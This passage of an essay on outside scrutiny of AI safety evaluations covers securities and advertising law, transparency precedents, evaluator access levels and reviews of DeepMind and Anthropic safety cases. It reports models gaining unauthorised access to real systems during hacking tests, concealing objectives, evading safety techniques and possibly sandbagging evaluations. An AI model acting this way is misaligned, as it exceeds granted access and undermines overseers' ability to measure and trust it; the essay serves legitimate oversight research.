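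This is a close legal parallel to the argument for opening evaluations. The directors were asking shareholders to make a decision based partly on an expert's work, and the judge ordered them to explain that work before the decision. But later Delaware decisions have held that shareholders are not entitled to all the data they would need to redo the valuation. Similarly, a fair summary of a safety evaluation would cover its methods, main assumptions and range of results, but not include the transcripts.

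The larger difference is that directors already owe legal duties to their shareholders, whereas a developer has no comparable relationship with someone who might suffer from a cyberattack. This is true even of Anthropic, which is a *public benefit corporation*. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law its directors owe those people no duty that they can enforce, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance.

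### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, before it listed its shares. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Much of what the section discloses about safety testing is unfavourable to the company.

Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The words "have been" matter legally because, in a 2023 decision involving Facebook, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something *could* happen when it already has. Anthropic also stated that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to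 make chemical or biological weapons.

The filing raises doubts about the tests. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and the company warned that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors a misaligned model could undermine that work. Investors who later read a favourable result in a system card will have had fair warning that the method behind it may be losing accuracy.

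Mills reported Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. *Omnicare* covers this kind of conclusion, since an investor would assume that the company had searched the transcripts carefully before stating it.

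The filing's tone is less reassuring than some of Anthropic's public statements. Before the listing, a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This answer is consistent with the filing, because even the strongest safeguards can be incomplete. But someone who read only the news story would not learn that people had already got past them.

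Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that even the filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. The law on half-truths does little about such emphasis. A critic would need to identify a material fact that Anthropic left out, and investors who were told of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" would struggle to claim that the company hid the general danger.

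A long list of warnings is also different from an evaluation that someone has checked. Anthropic stated on the document's cover, as every company must, that neither the SEC nor any other regulator had judged whether the document was accurate or adequate. The warnings protect Anthropic if its safeguards fail, but they do not let an investor check how well the safeguards work.

### "Tests prove" in advertising

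The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US ban on deceptive advertising, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement says that "tests prove" something, the company must have at least the level of evidence it advertises. If the company does not specify its evidence, the FTC decides how much is reasonable by considering, among other things, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of better evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A false claim that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon could do immense harm, which would justify requiring strong evidence.

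Competitors can also sue over false advertising. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil gave engines better protection at start-up. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster, but not that it reduced wear, because oil left over from the last drive was already protecting the parts. The Second Circuit upheld an order against the claim. A developer would make the same mistake if it cited a multiple-choice test on virology as proof that a model could not guide someone through laboratory work.

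The FTC has applied these principles to AI products. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general writing. Workado had developed the tool on academic text. The company agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence and to keep the evidence for any claims it made.

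A Texas case concerned something closer to a safety evaluation. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI software that summarises patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but in a 2024 settlement it agreed to explain what any such figure meant and how it had calculated it. This opens the evaluation to modest outside scrutiny, but only when the company chooses to advertise a figure.

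Neither case involved tests for catastrophic risks. A half-truth can have more serious consequences when a company tells it to a regulator. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the federal road-safety regulator described the collision but omitted the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

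It is less clear whether advertising law covers a system card. A developer could argue that the card is a technical report, not an advertisement. That argument would be much weaker if the developer's sales staff quoted the card's results to customers.

### What a misled reader can obtain

The main obstacle for investors is that they usually need evidence before they can obtain more from the company. Under *Omnicare*, they must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that made its opinion misleading, which the U.S. Supreme Court called "no small task". Alleging only that the company did not reveal the basis of its opinion is not enough. Congress has also barred most discovery in private securities suits while a judge considers whether to dismiss the case. An investor who suspects that a developer ran five tests and cited one will therefore probably need a leak, a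 whistleblower or a visible failure.

The omitted fact must also be material. Investors might care little about a jailbreak that was unlikely to affect a company's profits, even if it could badly hurt a few people. But a company cannot treat a failure as immaterial just because it is rare. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports of a cold remedy destroying people's sense of smell could be material even though they were too few to be statistically significant. One reproducible jailbreak that gave users weapons knowledge could be material for similar reasons.

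These laws give little protection to people outside the transaction. Shareholders can sue over a fall in the share price, but a cyberattack victim who never bought shares or used the model cannot sue under these securities laws. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing offers little to the rest of the public and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Some AI laws, including California's, prohibit certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk even if no one has bought anything.

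The usual remedies do not open the evaluation to outside scrutiny either. Investors who win their suit receive money, and a regulator can order a company to pay a penalty or correct its claim. If a suit goes ahead, the claimants may see the tests through discovery, but the public usually does not.

In 1971 the FTC began ordering whole industries, including makers of cars, air conditioners and electric razors, to submit the evidence behind their advertisements, and it made the submissions public. By 1984 it had decided to rely instead on confidential requests to individual companies. It can still demand a developer's tests this way, but customers generally cannot. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a California appeal court held that only public officials could require an advertiser to substantiate its claims. Private plaintiffs had to prove that the claims were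 false or misleading, which is difficult without seeing the advertiser's tests.

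## What opening an evaluation means and who gets to look

A developer that opens an evaluation has to choose what to show and to whom, and it can usually show more to a smaller audience. It could publish its scores for everyone, or let one expert read the complete test records under a confidentiality agreement, and it could describe either as outside scrutiny.

### A model that fails thirty times

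Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It builds a replica of one and runs the model against it 30 times, and the model fails every time. The developer releases the model and writes in the system card that the model "cannot carry out this kind of attack".

Thirty failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%. If the model's success rate on the test is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 straight failures is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who ran the model 30 times would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1%.

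The bound also applies only to the test as the developer ran it, and it means little to outsiders unless they know how hard the testers tried. Astra needed 12 hours to break an operating system's defences, so a test that stopped after one hour would have recorded that it failed.

| What the developer shows | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The conclusion: the model "cannot" do it | Whether the developer's later statements and actions are consistent with the conclusion |
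| The scores: no successes in 30 runs | The upper bound, and whether "cannot" overstates the result |
| The method: time limits, tools, prompts, model version, other versions of the test | Whether the testers gave the model a fair chance, and whether they tested the model that the developer released |
| The test items and transcripts | Whether each failure reflected a lack of ability, and how close the model came |
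| Access to the model | Whether another team can make it succeed |

Suppose a reviewer reads the 30 transcripts and finds that the model refused the task in 12 runs and the test software crashed in another 8. Only 10 runs measured the model's ability, so the upper bound rises from 10% to 26%. If the model had found a way in but run out of time in several of those 10, the reviewer would have good reason to expect a success under a longer limit, though the published score would be the same.

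A reviewer with access to the model could fix the software, extend the limit and try again. One success would refute the developer's claim, while more failures would support it but could not rule out that the model was failing on purpose.

### The assumptions behind a failed attempt

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a developer should state and justify the assumptions that connect its test results to its claim of safety. For a model that already exists, the first assumption they discuss is that the developer has thought of every important way the model could do harm. For instance, a test on a replica network covers technical break-ins, but not a model that persuades an employee to hand over a password.

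The test task also has to require the same skills as the dangerous one, or a model's failure on the replica isn't reassuring. If the replica contains no carelessly stored passwords, a model could fail there and still break into a real company that has them. One of the Anthropic models that broke into real systems during testing used a password it had found.

Finally, the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability, which researchers call *elicitation*. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to show this for misuse by criminals, provided it gives testers advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no current way to show it for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because such a model could have abilities that nobody knows how to elicit, or could deliberately underperform.

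A developer that cites the 30 failures as a reason to train a larger model must also assume that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and that the gap will be long enough for it to notice the signs and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think neither assumption can be justified at present.

One proposal would have developers publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, with justifications, wherever that is safe. Outside experts would assess them, and regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Giving regulators that power goes well beyond opening an evaluation, but a published list of assumptions would be useful without it. The list would reveal few secrets and show reviewers where to look. It could also become boilerplate, since any developer can write that it assumes it elicited the model's capabilities adequately. Its value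 therefore depends largely on whether the experts can see enough to dispute such claims.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | When it might suit |
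|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Yes-or-no statements, for example on whether any results conflicted | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and train the model further on chosen data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | See and alter the model's internal workings | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on evaluation results |

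At AL1, a reviewer could attack the replica network but would have only the developer's word about the original 30 runs. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance, stating that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

One of the internal signals at AL2 is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. A reviewer who can read these probabilities can estimate a small chance of a dangerous answer without running the test thousands of times, at least when the answer is short. A few runs could easily miss that chance. A model that gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time would give none in 30 tries more than half the time.

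Outside reviewers need time as much as they need access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. In 2025 the UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents are of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read them.

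They suggest that AL3 might suit a release that depends on evaluation results, which comes close to making reliance on an evaluation the test for access. But they offer the levels as a way to describe access, and do not argue that developers are obliged to provide it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors spend a few weeks or months running their own tests on a model, interviewing key staff and reading a limited set of documents. At AAL-2 they also rerun a sample of the developer's tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and read records of how the company made its decisions. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the 30 attacks and find out who chose the time limit.

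AAL-3 involves years of oversight, full access to the model's internals and the authority to investigate anything of concern. AAL-4 would rule out significant deliberate deception, such as forged transcripts. Neither is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for developers of leading models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, which limits what the public should infer from a favourable report.

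The two scales do not match exactly. For example, Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-1 some internal signals that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about a public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. They want findings to lapse automatically when circumstances change, so if the developer gave its model a new hacking tool after the 30 runs, the old result would no longer apply.

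### Who could look

The *public* includes experts whom the developer did not choose and who may notice what its staff missed, but the developer cannot take back what it has published. Members of the public can also test a released model, although Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing and that some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith, and that universities or nonprofits help decide who qualifies. Even with these protections, the public could test the model only after its release and with its safeguards on, so it could not repeat most of the tests the developer relied on to release the model.

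A *regulator* can demand evidence and act on it, but may lack the staff to analyse a thousand transcripts. A *vetted reviewer*, such as METR or a security firm, may have the expertise but often depends on the developer for access. An *opponent in court* can have a judge enforce disclosure, but usually after the harm has happened.

Disputes over weedkiller, DNA software and radio interference show how courts and lawmakers have matched evidence to these audiences.

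### The glyphosate studies

In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, a common weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. They disagreed partly because EFSA had used unpublished industry studies that the cancer agency had not assessed.

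Four members of the European Parliament asked to see the studies. EFSA released the raw data and tables of findings from 75 of them, but withheld the sections describing the methods and discussing the results. It argued that releasing those sections could harm the companies that had paid for the research, and that scientists could check its conclusions from the data. This was much like publishing the result of every attack on the replica network but not the time limit or the tools.

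In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), the EU General Court annulled EFSA's refusal to release the 12 studies still in dispute, which the members of parliament considered the most important. Under EU law, the public interest in disclosure automatically outweighs commercial interests when information "relates to emissions into the environment". The court held that this covered research on how a weedkiller in actual use affects human health, because the public must be able to check whether the assessment behind an approval was correct. EFSA argued that people could scrutinise its conclusions using what it had already published, but the court treated this as irrelevant. On the same day, the court annulled EFSA's refusal to release two toxicity studies used to set the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies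 of glyphosate*.

The court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Its reasoning also depends on a rule about emissions, which would not cover a test of an AI model. Where that rule does not apply, EU bodies may withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

The EU soon adopted a broader rule for the food chain, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), partly in response to a citizens' petition against glyphosate. It took effect in March 2021, according to *The European Transparency Regulation*, an overview by ANSES, the French food safety agency. EFSA must now publish the studies that support an application without waiting for a request. A company can keep certain items confidential, such as its manufacturing process, if it shows that publication could significantly harm it. But it cannot use the exceptions for its process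 or its product's composition to hide information relevant to safety. The European Commission and national governments can ask to see everything.

The regulation also makes selective reporting harder. Companies must notify EFSA of each study when they commission it, and EU laboratories must do the same. If a company leaves a study out of its application without a valid reason, the application fails. The company can apply again with the missing study, but EFSA waits six months before starting to assess the new application.

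A similar register would make it harder for a developer to run five versions of a safety test and cite only the one the model passed. The EU rule covers only studies meant to support an application. An AI rule could likewise cover only tests meant to support a release, since registering every experiment would be impractical. A developer might then label its early runs as exploratory and register only the version it expected the model to pass, so reviewers would still need to ask about earlier attempts.

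Ní Chearnaigh's *Piecemeal Transparency* (2021) gives the reform a mixed appraisal. The reform's strength comes from the product approval system, because a company that withholds a study may be refused approval. AI developers usually don't need such approval.

### DNA software in State v. Pickett

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The DNA on the guns was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a particular person is to have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. It linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers wanted to examine the program's source code before a judge decided whether the method was reliable enough to use in court.

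Cybergenetics, the maker, replied that the code was a trade secret and that more than 30 validation studies and publications supported the program. Its co-founder did not mention that he and other current or former staff had taken part in the studies. The company offered to let a defence expert read the code at a time and place the company chose, under video surveillance and with only pen and paper for notes. The expert would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. The co-founder estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years.

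The defence expert objected that he needed to run the code and discuss it with specialists in other fields. The trial judge refused to order more access, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The court wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer" and held that a defendant who shows a particular need may have the code and the records of testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order that limits how the defence can use them.

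The court relied partly on earlier reviews. One had found significant errors in a breathalyser's code. Another had shown that a DNA program used in thousands of New York prosecutions did not work as intended. The court also described errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but STRmix (2021) responded that some statements about its software in the case's briefs were incorrect.

A validation study can show that a method works in general without showing that a particular version of the software implements it correctly. According to a brief in *Pickett*, the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. AI evaluations have the same problem. The design of OpenAI's protein test was sound, but a label in the software revealed the answer.

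The terms of access matter too. A reviewer who is allowed to read a few transcripts on a locked laptop, but not to rerun anything or consult a colleague, is in much the same position as the expert with pen and paper, even though the developer could truthfully say that it had let an outsider look.

In *Pickett*, the court ordered disclosure only so that a man accused of murder could challenge novel scientific evidence. The decision does not give the public or potential victims a right to examine AI models. It still shows that restricting who can look can resolve a dispute over trade secrets. Both sides had already agreed to exclude experts who were developing competing software.

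### The FCC's redacted studies

In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, set rules for sending internet traffic over power lines, which can interfere with radio. It judged that the risk of harmful interference was low, citing its engineers' field studies. After adopting the rules, it released five of these studies with parts blacked out, saying the hidden passages were internal opinions or preliminary results it had not relied on. The American Radio Relay League, which represents amateur radio operators, sued.

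In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ruled largely in the League's favour on the disclosure of technical studies. When a US agency makes a rule of this kind, it must let the public comment on the technical studies behind it. The court held that the FCC could not rely on its studies while hiding parts that might contain contrary evidence, caveats or explanations of the methods. The FCC could reject some of its engineers' conclusions, but it had to disclose them and explain why it rejected them.

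The League could not prove that the hidden pages would have changed the outcome, because it had not seen them. The court required only that the League have something useful to say about them. The judges had read the pages privately, and the FCC had left visible the heading "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL", which referred to the technology in dispute. Outsiders who want to see a developer's unpublished tests have the same difficulty, and a similarly low standard would help them.

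The FCC had assumed that the interference would fade quickly with distance. After the agency released the full studies, the League (ARRL) quoted one as finding "virtually no decay 230 m from coupler", the device that feeds the signal into the power line. In *It Seems to Us Now We Know*, the League's chief executive, Sumner, argued that the FCC's technical staff had known the assumption was wrong. He was a party to the dispute, but the quoted finding seems hard to reconcile with the rule.

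This is the closest of the three precedents to a duty triggered by reliance. Because the FCC had chosen to base a decision on the studies, the D.C. Circuit ordered it to disclose them, including the unfavourable parts.

But that law applies to federal agencies when they make rules, and companies that release products face no equivalent. The court also called its holding narrow and noted that the FCC had not claimed that full disclosure would threaten any other confidentiality interest. One of the three judges, Brett Kavanaugh, dissented in part, citing a Supreme Court decision that limits judges' power to add to agencies' procedures. The majority answered that it was enforcing a requirement already in the statute. An agency that based an AI rule on a developer's tests might face the same demand to publish them, but the developer could object on grounds of trade secrets or security, which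 the FCC had not done.

### Dangerous knowledge, trade secrets and spoiled tests

Developers have good reasons to keep some material from the public, but those reasons may not justify withholding it from every other audience.

*Dangerous knowledge* is the most serious concern. The transcript of a successful biology test might contain instructions for making a pathogen, and the transcript of a jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that even a list of assumptions could alert attackers to a threat they had not considered. A reviewer with security clearance can read such material in a secure room without publishing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting the most hazardous reports to evaluators with strong security, logging what they open, and removing sensitive details that do not affect the result. Someone other than the developer should check those removals,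 as a judge can in a lawsuit.

Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a few documents may be so dangerous that no outsider except a government body should see them. That would justify a very small outside audience, but not letting the developer keep the evidence to itself.

*Trade secrets* are mainly a problem if competitors can see them. A regulator's staff can be under a legal duty of secrecy, and a reviewer can sign an agreement not to work for a rival. Even so, a reviewer who examines several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Reviewers with AL2 access might also be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities they see. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own computers and controlling which tools reviewers use.

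The EU's approach to pesticides would protect AI developers less well than it protects pesticide makers. The EU publishes a company's studies but bars competitors from using them to support their own applications. This protects a pesticide maker because its competitors need such studies to get approval. An AI company, however, could read about a rival's monitoring system and build a similar one. It therefore makes sense to show the detailed design only to reviewers and regulators. Several AI laws let developers redact trade secrets from public reports.

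Publishing a test's questions risks spoiling the test. A vetted reviewer can read them without spoiling it, as long as they don't paste them into an AI service that keeps them. The reviewer could also write new questions of the same kind, and would have reason to suspect a leak if the model did much better on the old ones. The developer can publish the questions once it retires the test.

In the example of the 30 attacks, the developer could tell the public the number of runs, the upper bound, the time limit, the general type of tools, how many versions of the test it had run, and its main assumptions. A vetted reviewer would get the transcripts, the replica network and the model. The regulator would get the reviewer's full report and could ask for anything else. If someone later sued, their experts could see the relevant records under a protective order.

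Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the reviewer. If the reviewer may say only that it has no concerns, readers get a second conclusion they cannot check. The reviewer therefore needs to be free to publish what it examined, what the developer withheld and whether it disagrees. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

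### The EPA's "secret science" rule

Demanding too much openness can also weaken safety. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule requiring its staff to give more weight to important studies of pollution and health if others could check the underlying data. Supporters said the agency should not base costly regulations on "secret science". Critics replied that the rule would discount or exclude sound research that relied on private medical records.

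Their main example was Harvard's *Six Cities* study, which followed about 8,000 adults and found higher death rates in cities with dirtier air. The study had helped justify limits on fine particles. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the records. A federal court struck down the rule within a month, with the agreement of the EPA's new leadership, because the agency lacked the authority to adopt it that way. The court did not rule on the scientific criticism.

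Outsiders had been able to scrutinise the *Six Cities* data even though the data were confidential. In the late 1990s, the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the original records without making them public. The team broadly confirmed the findings in 2000. A vetted reviewer could check a safety evaluation in the same way.

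A rule that let governments consider only fully published AI evaluations would repeat the problem the critics described. It would exclude many biology tests because their contents are dangerous, and many of the more reliable tests because their questions have to stay secret. It could also help a careless developer. If a government institute found that its model gave usable instructions for a weapon, the developer could argue that the finding did not count because the institute could not publish the evidence.

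## What developers disclose and what outside reviewers have found

The argument for requiring outside scrutiny assumes that a developer's own summary does not give outsiders a fair chance to test its evidence. Since 2025, several outside groups have examined developers' safety arguments in detail. Some saw only published documents, while others read private records and interviewed staff, so their findings give some idea of what each kind of access can reveal.

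### What companies publish, and when

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an edition of its AI Safety Index in which outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all got some form of D. The grades are now a year old, and they cover much besides disclosure, such as company governance and the harm current products do. The experts relied largely on public documents and the companies' own answers, so they could not check most of the test results.

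*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company says it will identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how it will govern the whole process. The scores are based on what companies have promised, so a company could score well and still run a bad safety test.

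The timing of disclosure varies as much as its content. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This may well have been right, but it was itself a judgement about safety, and OpenAI gave outsiders little information to check it. A late report can still help critics and researchers, but not a customer or official who has to make a decision on the day of the release.

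### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind has published a much fuller argument than most system cards contain. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with the wrong goals would need two abilities: stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation.
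2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm in this way.

DeepMind has to show only that the model lacks one of the two abilities. But the argument depends heavily on its first step, the claim that a model needs both to cause severe harm. If that claim is wrong, low test scores would not be reassuring.

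*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports on six reviewers' examination of DeepMind's argument. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They worked from public documents and had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument explicitly and for publishing its tests.

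The reviewers also found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper it had described severe harm as something that significantly harms humanity, and had left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also had not specified whether its claim was about the model alone or the model with the tools and memory that Google's staff might give it. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to a small research team or to all of Google's approximately 185,000 employees.

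The first step of the argument rested partly on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind observed that companies have generally managed to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy and offered two accidents as counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, caused losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

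The second example is weaker than the first because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that it was thinking of deliberate harm and that both examples were mistakes. To defend the premise that way, it would have to explain why oversight that misses an honest mistake would reliably catch deliberate harm. The premise might still be true, but DeepMind gave little evidence for it, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

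The reviewers were less critical of the tests. They thought the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that the model lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. Many of the abilities tested also make a product more useful, so the company had commercial reasons to improve them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observation would invalidate it.

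The reviewers read DeepMind's safety policy and the model card but could not establish whether the company had used the argument to decide on a release or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards they would apply to a release decision, and set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people assessing their own work. How harsh their verdict should sound depends on the argument's purpose, because a document that justifies giving a model to thousands of staff probably needs a full analysis of hazards and a research paper does not. A rule that required outside scrutiny only when a developer relied on an evaluation would have the same difficulty, since outsiders would first have to find out whether the developer had relied on it. A developer could settle this by stating in one sentence which decision each safety case supports.

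Almost all these problems were visible in the published text, so this example is evidence against a strong version of the premise that outsiders need private access. If a developer publishes its reasoning, competent readers can find undefined terms and unsupported steps. But the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it could do harm. They wrote that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. They could not tell whether DeepMind had counted its test results correctly.

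### A missing answer in Anthropic's survey

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. These reports are unusually easy to criticise point by point. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. It also has sections on the limits of the analysis and on what Anthropic redacted.

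In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Some of its evidence came from a survey about how people inside the company used the model. In May, METR (2026) published a review of this argument, for which Anthropic had shared some non-public material.

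METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, an error that matters more in a small survey and would have been very hard to spot from Anthropic's summary alone. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before it automated the work completely.

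METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6. METR's evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered the expected changes and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

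Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but the evidence it presented should not have convinced a careful reader. People who accepted the report in February were trusting the company's judgement more than its evidence, whether or not they realised it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report contained a more delicate example, involving the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets the threshold when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

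In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR later read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

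The public statement was true as a summary of Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had a reason for leaning towards "not yet". But readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, which is most of what they would want to know when the threshold is 2. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference. This looks much like the half-truths that securities law is meant to prevent, though no court has considered it.

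In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. However, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. A crossing would still matter because a developer's own policy ties its precautions to its thresholds.

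On the same day, METR published a broader investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

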